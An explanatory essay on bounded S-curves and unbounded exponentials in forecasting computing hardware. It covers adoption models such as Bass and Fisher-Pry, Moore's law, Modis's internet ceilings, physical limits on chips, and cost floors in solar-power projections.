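# Bounded S-curves and unbounded exponentials in forecasts of computing hardware

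## Bounded and unbounded curves, and why the difference matters for computing

Since about 1940, computing hardware has improved by a roughly constant percentage a year. Some forecasters, most prominently the inventor Ray Kurzweil, extend that trend to a singularity, a time when machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to follow. Others, among them the physicist Theodore Modis, argue that the trend must level off. The Computer History Museum's account of Moore's law, the best-known of these trends, quotes Intel co-founder Gordon Moore as saying in 2003, "No exponential change continues forever."

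Forecasters in both camps fit a curve to past data and extend it into the future. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, call this trend extrapolation and note that its success depends on choosing a suitable curve. One candidate is the exponential, which grows by a constant percentage each year and has no upper limit. The other is the sigmoid, or S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off as it approaches a maximum value, called the ceiling. For a falling quantity such as cost, the limit is a floor.

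The growth rate of computing power has been only roughly constant, and it has varied a lot between decades. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) found that computer power grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, after a century in which efficiency had improved perhaps tenfold in all. Nordhaus's later paper, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, put the total gain since manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard of comparison. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Nordhaus's annual rate was under 30 percent in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent after 1980. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. That slowdown could be the start of the bend in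 an S-curve, or another slow period like the 1960s.

### The exponential and the logistic curve

The formula for an exponential is

x(t) = x0·e^(at)

Here x(t) is the quantity at time t, x0 is its value at time zero, e is the constant 2.718..., and a is the growth rate. The quantity's doubling time is constant and equals 0.693/a. Nordhaus's 55 percent a year corresponds to an a of about 0.44 and a doubling every 1.6 years. If a is negative, the quantity declines exponentially.

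The commonest sigmoid is the logistic curve:

x(t) = M/(1 + e^(-a(t-t0)))

M is the ceiling. The date t0 is the inflection point, when growth starts to slow and the quantity x is exactly half of M. As before, a is a growth rate, but here it is only the initial one. The quantity grows by a·x·(1 - x/M) per unit of time, which is proportional both to its current level and to the fraction of the ceiling that remains.

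This last factor explains why a logistic curve looks exponential early on. When the quantity has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, 99 percent is still left, so it grows at 99 percent of its starting rate, and the slowdown is too small to notice. The table compares a logistic that starts growing at 55 percent a year with an exponential that starts the same way. "Penetration" is the level reached as a percentage of the ceiling.

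| Penetration of the logistic | Time | Growth rate, as a share of the starting rate | The exponential, as a percentage of the same ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5 years before inflection | 99% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 5 years before | 90% | 11% |
| 50% | inflection | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 5 years after | 10% | 900% |
| 99% | 10.5 years after | 1% | 9,900% |

Up to 10 percent penetration, the two curves differ by about a tenth, which ordinary scatter in the data can easily hide. Ten years later they differ by a factor of ten. So a forecaster with only the early data can fit either curve well but will get very different forecasts.

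The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the logistic curve in 1838, after reading Thomas Malthus, to correct the exponential model of population for the limits set by crowding. Biologists later found that it described bacteria in broth and fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. In the middle of the twentieth century, sociologists and economists found the same curve in the spread of innovations, such as hybrid corn among farmers. The mechanism is similar, since users pass an innovation on to non-users, and the number of non-users shrinks. The Bass and Fisher-Pry models, two standard tools of technology forecasting, build on this idea. Applying the logistic to the speed or cost of a machine takes more justification, because there is no shrinking pool of non-users.

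### Linear and logarithmic scales

On a linear scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, an exponential runs along the bottom of the chart and then shoots up. The apparent take-off has no significance, because the last few doublings fill most of the chart's height wherever the chart ends. Extending the time axis moves the "knee". A logistic curve on the same scale is a symmetrical S.

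On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential becomes a straight line on this scale because, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains, a straight line means a constant growth rate. (Moore's original graph used this scale.) A logistic starts along the same straight line, then bends and flattens at its ceiling.

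Most charts of computing progress use a logarithmic scale, which makes long trends easy to read but the start of a slowdown hard to see. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* plots a rise from 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 to 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. The points follow a roughly straight line across more than seven powers of ten. At its inflection point, a logistic curve has half the value of the exponential it initially followed, a gap that would take up only about 4 percent of the vertical axis on a chart covering that range.

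### Adoption, performance and cost

People often conflate a technology's adoption, performance and cost when they argue about S-curves. Each can follow an S-curve, but the reasons for expecting a limit differ.

An adoption curve plots the share of possible users who have taken something up. Whatever the technology, that share cannot pass 100 percent, so the curve must eventually flatten. Home computers are an example. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*, 8 percent of American households owned one in 1984 and 79 percent did in 2015. If ownership had kept growing at its average percentage rate for those years, it would have reached 100 percent by about 2018 and exceeded it afterward. A different survey, reported in the bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (2024), found 92 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2021.

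The share of people who use the internet cannot exceed 100 percent, but we cannot tell from that limit alone how far below it the curve will level off. The United Nations' telecommunication agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 76 percent of the world's people use the internet, with 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones. Those figures fit either a ceiling near 100 percent that poor countries will reach late or a lower ceiling.

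Most AI systems run on the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures their performance from the mid-2000s through 2025. Speed on 16-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind that AI favors, doubled every 1.43 years, and speed on 32-bit arithmetic every 1.67 years. The size and bandwidth of the memory outside the chip doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Performance is therefore several curves with different slopes, and a program that spends its time waiting for data will improve at the slower rates. None of these quantities is a share of a total, so none has a built-in maximum, and anyone who claims a ceiling has to argue for it from physics, engineering or economics.

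Forecasters usually account for cost using price-performance, the amount of computation that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The research group Epoch AI estimates that price-performance for AI chips rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. It grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Price-performance can improve even as chip prices rise. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

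The cost of a unit of computation is the inverse of price-performance, so a ceiling on price-performance is a floor under cost. A cost that halves every two years can keep halving forever without reaching zero, so the fact that cost cannot fall below zero does not imply that the trend will stop. A floor that would stop the trend has to be above zero, and it needs an argument just as a performance ceiling does. Forecasters who think they have such a floor often fit a Gompertz curve, an asymmetric relative of the logistic.

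Evidence about one quantity therefore does not carry over to another. Computer adoption among American households is near its limit, but this is not evidence of how fast computers can become.

### Moore's law in 1965 and in 1975

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The original version, in Moore (1965), *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was about the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. Adding components at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and the package, but beyond some number so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. The cheapest number was about 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. It had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason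 for that to change for at least ten years, so he forecast 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum, the line behind this forecast went through only five data points.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth in chip complexity into three contributions. Under the annual doubling rule, the complexity of the most advanced chips should have grown about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Moore expected the first two contributions to continue as before, but the third was close to exhausted because the newest memory chips already packed their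 components nearly as tightly as possible. Moore expected it to add another factor of four at most, and therefore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

This two-year doubling is the version that became famous, although Our World in Data, like many others, dates it to 1965. The rate came from an argument that one of three factors contributing to growth was approaching its limit. Overall growth therefore slowed, but it continued because the other two factors were not approaching theirs.

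The number of transistors on a chip still roughly doubles every two years, depending on what one counts as a chip. Extending this trend from Our World in Data's 2021 figure gives about 320 billion transistors in 2026. NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU has 336 billion, but they are split between two pieces of silicon in a single package. That is 168 billion per piece, about half the projected number.

### Exponential against hyperbolic growth

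Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth and, unlike it, becomes infinite at a definite date, though people often use "exponential" for any growth that seems to be running away. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) compares exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth in a study of world population. It assumes that a population grows in proportion to its size, at some rate per head. If that rate stays constant, growth is exponential. If the rate falls steadily as the population grows, because individuals compete for food and space, growth is logistic. *Doomsday* proposes that among humans the rate rises with population, making growth hyperbolic, because people can communicate and cooperate, and a larger population does so more effectively.

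The mathematics is short. Following the version that the MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, uses for teaching, suppose that

dP/dt = k·P^(1+r)

where P is the population and k and r are positive constants. Dividing by P^(1+r) and integrating gives

P(t) = 1/(r·k·(T - t))^(1/r)

for some fixed date T. As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and P goes to infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Doubling times make the contrast with the exponential plain. An exponential needs the same time for every doubling, so infinitely many doublings take forever. When r is 1, each doubling of a hyperbola takes half as long as the one before: 32 years, then 16, then 8. Those intervals add up to 64 years, and infinitely many doublings fit inside them.

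Von Foerster and colleagues fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by only about 7 percent, and the curve reached infinity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day in the paper's title, Friday, 13 November 2026, was a joke about von Foerster's birthday. That day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The formula did well for three decades but began to fail around 1993. For the start of 2010 it gives about 11 billion people, when there were about 7 billion. Cohen says von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The older data do look hyperbolic, though. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted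 the record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first and hyperbolic from about 1700, with the new curve reaching infinity in 2030.

A hyperbola fitted to a physical quantity must fail before the date at which it becomes infinite, because nothing physical can be infinite. An exponential is finite at every date. Hardware that improves by 55 percent a year will still have finite performance in 2045 and in 2100, even if the percentage itself keeps rising exponentially. Because an exponential has no date at which it becomes infinite, a forecaster who derives a singularity from one has to choose a level of computing power, argue that it is enough to transform the world, and calculate when the curve reaches it. The formula also doesn't show when growth will end, so a critic who expects a ceiling has to argue for it on other grounds.

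## Adoption curves and the maximum number of users

An adoption curve levels off because the number of possible users is limited, but a forecaster still has to estimate that number. It depends on price, income and what the technology can do, all of which can change while the curve is still rising.

### Imitation and the Bass model

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, each owner of a new device tells one person a year about it, and anyone without the device who hears about it buys one. With 10 owners, nearly every conversation reaches someone without the device, so the town gains about 10 owners that year. With 500 owners, half the conversations are with people who already have one, and the gain is 250. With 900 owners, only one conversation in ten leads to a sale, and the gain is 90. Percentage growth slows throughout, even though the device is just as good and each owner talks about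 it just as much. Adoption follows a logistic curve, with the town's population as the ceiling.

Under this rule a device with no owners would never get any. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass dealt with that by adding buyers who don't need an example to follow:

dn/dt = (p + q·n/m)·(m - n)

The number of people who have adopted is n, and the market size, m, is the number who ever will. The last bracket is the number who have yet to adopt, and the first bracket is the fraction of those people who adopt per year. The coefficient of innovation, p, covers people who adopt regardless of what others do, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the influence of existing users, which grows with their share of the market.

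For consumer goods, p averages about 0.03 and q about 0.38. With those values, non-adopters adopt at a rate of 3 percent a year at launch. New adoptions peak after 6.2 years, at 11 percent of the market per year, when 46 percent of the market has adopted. At that point, non-adopters are adopting at a rate of about 20 percent a year. That rate keeps rising, but it applies to fewer people, so new adoptions fall. Shortly before year 12, more than 90 percent of the market has adopted.

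If p is zero, the Bass curve is exactly logistic. If p is larger than q, including when q is zero, sales are highest at launch and decline from then on, so the curve has no S shape.

The equation does not determine m. A forecaster can take it from a survey or a population count, or can fit it to early sales along with p and q, which is risky while the curve is unfinished. The equation also omits price, although it models what people buy. In 1994 Bass, Trichy Krishnan and Dipak Jain added price and advertising, and showed why the original model had worked without them. In their version, a price that falls by a constant percentage each year speeds up the curve but does not change its shape. The fitted values of p and q then include the effect of price, so a good fit is weak evidence that people are imitating each other.

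### Substitution and the Fisher-Pry model

In 1971 J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry applied the logistic curve to one technology replacing another. Let f be the new technology's share of the combined market. The ratio f/(1 - f) is its odds against the old one, so a share of 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1. Fisher and Pry's model is

ln(f/(1 - f)) = a·(t - t0)

where a is the growth rate and t0 is the date at which the two technologies have equal shares. The odds grow exponentially, without limit, while the share itself approaches 100 percent. Plotting the logarithm of the odds against time turns the S-curve into a straight line, which a forecaster can extend with a ruler.

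Suppose a new technology has 10 percent of the market, and four years later it has 25 percent. Its odds have tripled, from 1:9 to 1:3. If they keep tripling every four years, they will reach 1:1, then 3:1, then 9:1, which are shares of 50, 75 and 90 percent. Two early observations are enough to determine the rest of the curve only because the model assumes that the new technology will replace the old one completely, which sets the ceiling at 100 percent.

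Falling prices can produce the same straight line. Suppose the odds that a buyer chooses the new technology over the old one double whenever its relative price halves. If the relative price halves every two years, the odds double every two years, and the log-odds plot is straight. The market share levels off while the relative price keeps falling exponentially.

Straight-line projections on this plot have a mixed record outside computing. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, applied the method to the shares of wood, coal, oil and natural gas in the world's energy supply. The shares follow nearly straight lines for long stretches. His 1980s chart projected that natural gas would progressively replace oil, but two decades of later data showed that coal had kept more of the market than projected, at the expense of gas. Modis interprets the gap between coal's share and its line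 as a pressure on the system that environmentalists will probably express. This interpretation makes the model hard to refute, because any departure from the line can be taken as a reason to expect a return to it.

### Falling prices and different buyers

Adoption can also follow an S-curve without people influencing one another. In the threshold model, each person adopts a technology once its price falls below what it is worth to them. People value it differently because they have different incomes and different uses for it.

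Suppose a typical person values a device at 500 dollars, and valuations are lognormally distributed with a standard deviation of a factor of two. About 16 percent of people then value it at more than 1,000 dollars, and about 2 percent at more than 2,000. Suppose also that the price starts at 4,000 dollars and halves every two years.

| Year | Price | Share of people who have adopted |
|---|---|---|
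| 0 | $4,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | $2,000 | 2% |
| 4 | $1,000 | 16% |
| 6 | $500 | 50% |
| 8 | $250 | 84% |
| 10 | $125 | 98% |

Each halving of the price moves it one standard deviation along the distribution of people's valuations. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of adopters at year t is Φ(t/2 - 3), a curve that is hard to distinguish from a logistic by eye. The first cut lowers the price by 2,000 dollars and adds about 2 percent of people. The cut from 1,000 dollars to 500 adds 34 percent, because far more people's valuations fall in that range.

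These steps match the groups that the sociologist Everett Rogers described in 1962. He found that the time people take to adopt an innovation follows a bell curve, and he divided the curve at the standard deviations. In this example, the innovators, roughly the first 2.5 percent, buy before year 2. The early adopters, the next 13.5 percent, buy between years 2 and 4, and the early majority, the next 34 percent, buy between years 4 and 6.

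The price falls exponentially, at the same rate in year 10 as in year 0. Adoption stops growing because almost everyone has the device, so saturated adoption doesn't show that the technology has stopped improving. In year 20 the price would be about 4 dollars, and the adoption curve would have been flat for most of a decade.

If the price halved every four years instead of every two, adoption would take twice as long to reach each level. If a cost floor kept the price from falling below 250 dollars, adoption would level off at 84 percent. Someone looking only at the adoption curve could not tell whether the remaining 16 percent of people found the device too expensive or had no use for it at any price.

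Imitation and falling prices produce such similar adoption curves that the fit alone rarely shows which one caused the growth. A price freeze would help to distinguish them, because adoption should continue if people are imitating others and stop if they are waiting for a lower price. Most technologies probably involve some of both, since a telephone or a social network is worth more to each user when others have it.

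A 2018 method uses rates of improvement to predict when an adoption curve will start to rise steeply. It compares a new technology with the one it might replace and calculates when the newcomer's performance will catch up:

years to crossover = ln(performance gap)/(difference between the growth rates)

For example, a technology with a tenth of its rival's performance, improving by 40 percent a year against the rival's 5 percent, catches up in 8 years. (The formula uses continuous growth rates, the natural logarithms of 1.40 and 1.05.) The hypothesis is that this crossover coincides with the first bend of the adoption curve, when the market begins to reward innovators and new companies experiment with what customers want. The back-tests covered two cases, the transmission of music and of video over the internet. Both are known successes, so the tests don't measure how often the method would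 predict a take-off that never happens. The date is also sensitive to the inputs. If the newcomer improves by 30 percent a year instead of 40, the crossover takes almost 11 years.

### A test: Modis's internet forecast

Internet adoption is a test of whether a forecaster can find an adoption ceiling from the curve itself. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, concluded that growth in the percentage of people online was slowing everywhere. The percentages were 68 in the United States, 45 in Europe and 8 in the rest of the world. He declared the boom years over and expected no significant growth in the rest of the world for a couple of decades.

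Modis's 2012 chapter restated the forecast with definite ceilings. He wrote that the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72 percent and that the European Union, then at 67 percent, should not rise much higher. The rest of the world would go from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years. He attributed the difference between America and Europe partly to missing infrastructure but mostly to lifestyle, remarking that Europeans own fewer cars and never went to the moon.

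World Bank figures for the American and European outcomes are available from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *Internet users for the United States* runs to 2024, and *Internet users for the European Union* runs to 2023. ITU's latest estimate is that 6.3 billion people are online in 2026, out of about 8.3 billion. Even if all of the roughly 800 million people in the United States and the European Union were online, the other 5.5 billion users would be about 73 percent of the population elsewhere.

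| Region | Share online in the 2005 paper | Ceiling in the 2012 chapter | Latest share online |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 72% | 95% (2024) |
| European Union | 45% (Europe) | 67% | 90% (2023) |
| Rest of the world | 8% | 33% | about 73% (2026) |

All three ceilings were far too low. The rest-of-the-world forecast was for about 2022, so comparing it with the 2026 figure includes about four extra years of growth. ITU (2025) reported that the world figure rose three percentage points over the previous year. At that pace, the extra years would explain only about 12 of the 40 points of error.

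That part of the forecast was already doubtful when it was published. Asymco's *On the future of the internet and everything* (2014) put world internet use at 35 percent, or 2.5 billion people, at the end of 2012. Outside the United States and the European Union, the share was about 30 percent. Modis's figure of 18 percent was therefore out of date or counted differently, and the rest of the world was already close to the ceiling he had forecast it would take ten years to reach.

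The forecast ceiling of 72 percent for the United States looked right for much longer. From 2007 to 2015, the share of people online stayed between 70 and 75 percent and averaged 72.8. The FRED series then jumps from 74.6 percent in 2015 to 85.5 in 2016 and rises every year afterward. Some of that jump may come from a change in how the data were gathered. Our World in Data's *Share of the population using the Internet* (2026) notes that telecommunications figures traditionally came from operators, that household surveys have since supplied more of them, and that quality varies between countries. But the share rose another nine points between 2016 and 2024, which is also incompatible with a ceiling of 72 percent.

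The main reason for the miss is that the pool of possible users grew. Our World in Data gives ITU's definition of an internet user as anyone who has been online in the last three months, from any place and on any device, including a phone. In 2005, going online usually required owning or borrowing a computer and having a fixed line. A mobile phone needs neither, and according to ITU, 84 percent of people aged 10 and over worldwide now own one. Mobile networks that are 3G or newer reach 97 percent of the population. The median price of a basic mobile data plan has fallen to 1.2 percent of average income per head.

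In terms of the threshold model, the price of getting online fell below what it was worth to billions more people. Being online also became more valuable as there was more to do there and more people to do it with. A ceiling fitted to data from the desktop computer era could at best describe how many people would use the internet at the price and value it had then.

This explanation works better for poor countries than for the United States. Smartphones spread in the United States during the same years that the recorded share of Americans online was flat. Either the old figures missed people who used only phones, or smartphones went mostly to people who were already online.

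Modis did see that poor countries would not stay at 33 percent. In the same chapter he wrote that the number of users in Africa, China and India would eventually grow by a large factor, once those places had the infrastructure. But he got the timing of that growth wrong. He reasoned that periods of fast and slow growth in a chain of S-curves last about equally long, so a decade of slow growth should follow a decade of rapid growth. Instead, the share of people online outside the West roughly quadrupled from his 2005 figure by the end of 2012.

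Asymco read the same history differently. It plotted national figures on a log-odds scale, found that nearly all countries followed roughly straight lines, and concluded that they differed mainly in when they had started. On that view, a country with 18 percent of its people online is early on a curve that others have already climbed. Which view the data seem to support depends on the assumed ceiling. American use of 68 percent in 2005 was 94 percent of a 72 percent ceiling, so adoption looks almost finished. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the same figure gives odds of about 2 to 1, and adoption has a long way to go.

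According to ITU's latest figures, the share of people within reach of a mobile network is 21 percentage points higher than the share who use the internet, so coverage is no longer the main obstacle to getting online. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile plan still costs 6.1 percent of average income per head, against a widely used affordability target of 2 percent. In low-income countries, only 57 percent of people own a mobile phone. Worldwide, 86 percent of people aged 15 to 24 are online, compared with 74 percent of everyone else, so the share of people online should rise as younger generations replace older ones, even if no one who is offline now starts using the internet.

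In *Toward a new AI winter*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) built a model in which each technology grows logistically toward a ceiling that rises when related technologies are ahead of it and never falls. For example, mobile phones could raise the ceiling for internet use. They simulated ten technologies, each linked to about five others, and obtained plateaus followed by new growth, as in the history of computing. Such a model is weak as a forecasting tool because a ceiling that can rise will fit almost any series of pauses and recoveries, and the next rise depends on other technologies that the forecaster would also have to predict.

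### Demand and investment in hardware

The number of buyers and how much they spend affect how fast hardware improves, because their money pays for the factories and research behind the next generation of chips.

Sustained exponential growth in computing needs progress at three levels: the chip, the whole system and the community of users. A faster chip is of little use in a computer whose memory or cooling can't keep up, or on a program that can't be divided among many processors. If a tenth of a program's work has to happen in sequence, the program will run at most ten times faster, however many processors share the rest. This limit matters less for programs that handle large amounts of data, because they can use extra processors to handle more data. A faster system brings in money only if people have work for it to do.

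The number of users matters because chip factories keep getting more expensive. Rock's law is a rule of thumb that the cost of a factory doubles about every four years. If chip prices stay the same, the market for each new generation has to be at least twice as large as the last just to pay for the factory. New users cannot supply that growth for long. From the end of 2012 to 2026, the number of internet users grew by a factor of 2.5, while the cost of a factory would have grown about elevenfold under Rock's law. Bringing the remaining 2 billion people online would increase the number of users by only about a third.

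If each person buys the device in the threshold example only once, the number of buyers per year peaks in year 6. Because the price keeps falling, yearly revenue peaks sooner, in the middle of year 5, when only about 24 percent of people own the device. By year 10 revenue is below 3 percent of its peak. The makers can keep investing only if owners replace their devices, buy more computing each, or find new uses for it.

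Computing has had all three, and the amount that one person can use has no obvious maximum. ITU reports that a mobile broadband subscription in a high-income country averages 20 gigabytes a month, about six times as much as in a low-income country. An industry can therefore keep growing after it runs out of new customers, if its existing customers' demand for computation grows faster than the price falls. If halving the price leads them to buy less than twice as much, total spending shrinks, leaving less money for the next factory.

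Investment can also overshoot demand. A second model by Roman and Bertolotti tracks a product's supply, demand and investment. Investment grows when supply meets demand, and it pays for more supply, which then uses up the demand. If investment is too high, all three oscillate. When they combined this model with their network of related technologies, high investment or strong links between technologies produced irregular booms and busts. They warn that AI could go through such a bust. The model is theoretical, and its simulated technologies all share the same growth rates, so it offers a possible mechanism for a bust but doesn't predict when one would happen.

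A bust of this kind would slow hardware progress even though engineers still knew how to improve the hardware. On a chart of performance, the slowdown could look just like the approach to a physical limit. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs figures on spending as well as performance, and an independent estimate of the physical limit.

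## Performance ceilings and cost floors

A forecaster who has a limit for the machine itself, not just for its number of users, can build that limit into a curve as a performance ceiling or a cost floor.

### Gompertz curves and cost floors

The Gompertz curve is a sigmoid that passes its inflection point earlier than the logistic and then approaches its ceiling more slowly:

x(t) = M·e^(-e^(-a(t-t0)))

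As before, M is the ceiling and t0 is the inflection point, but a now measures how quickly growth slows. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz worked out the underlying formula in 1825 to describe human mortality. The inflection point comes at 37 percent of the ceiling, compared with 50 percent for a logistic curve. Going from 1 percent of the ceiling to the inflection point takes 1.5/a years, and going from there to 99 percent takes 4.6/a years, about three times as long. A logistic curve takes 4.6/a years for each of these stages.

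A logistic curve is almost exponential early on, but the percentage growth rate of a Gompertz curve falls by the same proportion every year from the start. The Gompertz curve therefore bends along its whole length on a logarithmic scale, so it is a poor fit for transistor counts, which have followed a roughly straight line for fifty years. If the growth rate of transistor counts had fallen by only a tenth in that time, a Gompertz curve would put the ceiling at about 10^63 times the present level, which is too high to be a limit in practice.

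For cost, the simplest bounded curve is an exponential decline toward a floor:

C(t) = Cmin + (C0 - Cmin)·e^(-kt)

C0 is the starting cost, Cmin is the floor, and k is the rate at which the gap between the current cost and the floor closes. If a unit of computation starts at 100 dollars, the floor is 10 dollars, and the gap halves every two years, k is about 0.35 per year.

| Year | Cost with a $10 floor | Fall over the previous two years | Cost with no floor |
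|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | | $100 |
| 2 | $55 | 45% | $50 |
| 4 | $32.50 | 41% | $25 |
| 6 | $21.30 | 35% | $12.50 |
| 8 | $15.60 | 26% | $6.30 |

Without a floor, the cost falls by 50 percent every two years. With a floor of 10 dollars, the percentage decline shrinks long before the cost gets near the floor, so the choice of floor affects a forecast from the first years. The curve with a floor is steepest at the beginning, so it isn't an S-curve. A falling Gompertz curve shrinks the ratio of cost to floor, rather than the difference between them. If the logarithm of that ratio halved every two years, the cost would fall from 100 dollars to 32, then 18, then 13.

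One way to justify a floor is to divide the cost into two parts. Perhaps 10 of the 100 dollars pay for raw materials and electricity, whose prices stay the same, and the other 90 pay for manufacturing, which gets cheaper by a constant percentage each year. The total then follows the curve in the table, even though manufacturing keeps getting cheaper. Anyone who proposes this kind of floor should be able to name the part of the cost that will not fall.

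### Where the limits come from

Some limits apply to every computer, and others only to computers built in a particular way. The most general limit comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Real chips need more, because random thermal motion would soon flip a bit held in place by so little energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much. It puts the energy for switching one logic gate in present chips at 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules, which is about 35,000 times Landauer's minimum at the low end.

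Landauer's limit applies to any technology that erases bits, and so to nearly all computing. Cooling a computer lowers the limit, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. Reversible computers, which would keep enough information to undo each step, could in principle avoid the limit, but they would require substantial changes to chip design.

The size of atoms limits how many transistors fit in one layer of a chip. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a forecast from 2022, takes 0.7 nanometers as the smallest possible transistor dimension, slightly wider than the repeating unit of a silicon crystal. In 2020, researchers built a prototype with a part that thin. Practical transistors may have to stay larger, because electrons can tunnel through barriers 1 to 3 nanometers thick.

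The features on today's chips are much further from atomic size than the names of their manufacturing processes suggest. In a "3-nanometer" process, according to Ho and colleagues, the gates of neighboring transistors are about 48 nanometers apart, and the industry's roadmap projects that distance to shrink only to 38 nanometers by 2037. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* points out that the roadmap's warnings are based on the minimum useful size of a transistor, not on the tools for making it. Atomic size limits only how densely the parts of any machine can fit together, so chipmakers can still stack layers on top of each other until heat becomes a problem.

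A chip turns all the electricity it uses into heat, which has to leave through its surface. Extra layers add heat without adding much surface, so most transistors in a tall stack would have to stay off most of the time. How much heat a chip produces depends on its technology, and forecasters have misjudged that before. In the early 2000s, the roadmap predicted that current leaking through idle transistors would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of the older, flat kind, as many as in NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, would leak about 520 watts. The same number of transistors with a raised fin, a design that became popular in the 2010s, would leak about 0.01 watts. The limit set by heat therefore depends on the chip's design and cooling system. A data center can also spread work over more chips,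 if it has the electricity.

Signal delay limits all computing because no signal travels faster than light. In one tick of the H100's clock, light in a vacuum covers 16 centimeters, and signals in real wires are slower. At 100 billion ticks a second, light would cover only 3 millimeters per tick, about a tenth of the chip's width. Thinner wires increase the delay because their electrical resistance rises by more than their capacitance falls. Signal delay restricts how soon one step of a calculation can use a result computed some distance away, but it doesn't limit the total work that many processors can do in parallel.

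The cost of chip factories puts an economic limit on shrinking transistors. Smaller transistors lower the cost of computing only if each one is cheaper to make. *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites industry analysts who expected a transistor from the 3-nanometer process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, to cost more than one from its 5-nanometer process. If factories keep getting more expensive and the market doesn't grow to match, companies may stop shrinking transistors well before physics forces them to. This limit depends on the manufacturing method and the size of the market, so a cheaper method or more spending by customers would move it.

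Computing speed can level off because demand for more of it falls, even when faster hardware is possible and affordable. A music player needs to decode sound only as fast as a person listens to it, so a processor a hundred times faster would be no more useful. The manufacturer will work on battery life or price instead. This ceiling applies only to a particular use, and a new use can bring back demand for speed, as AI has done.

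### Floors under the cost of solar power

Assumed cost floors are best documented for solar power. The models that inform international climate policy project the cost of each energy technology and use those costs to estimate how much of each the world will build. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected the floors that modelers set for solar power systems in work published from 1997 to 2020. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and modelers then set lower ones with little explanation. Way and colleagues looked for hard evidence for the floors and found none. They think most came from the modelers' own judgment.

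The modelers used floors for a practical reason. Many energy models assume Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A program that searches for the cheapest mix of technologies will then allocate most of the investment to whichever one is improving fastest, because buying more of it lowers its cost further. A floor prevents this and gives more plausible results, but a number chosen for that purpose is not an estimate of how cheap solar panels can get.

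Way and colleagues compared 2,905 projections, from nine modeling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent, but the actual decline was 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate gives a total fall of 23 percent, and the actual rate gives 80 percent. The models underestimated the decline partly because they included cost floors, which slow the projected decline well before the cost reaches the floor, as the table above shows. They also restricted how fast solar power could spread, and under Wright's law less production means less improvement.

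Way and colleagues add that a database of more than 100 technologies shows no obvious sign that costs fall more slowly as a technology matures. But a cost history cannot rule out a floor at a hundredth of the current cost, because a floor that low barely changes the present rate of decline.

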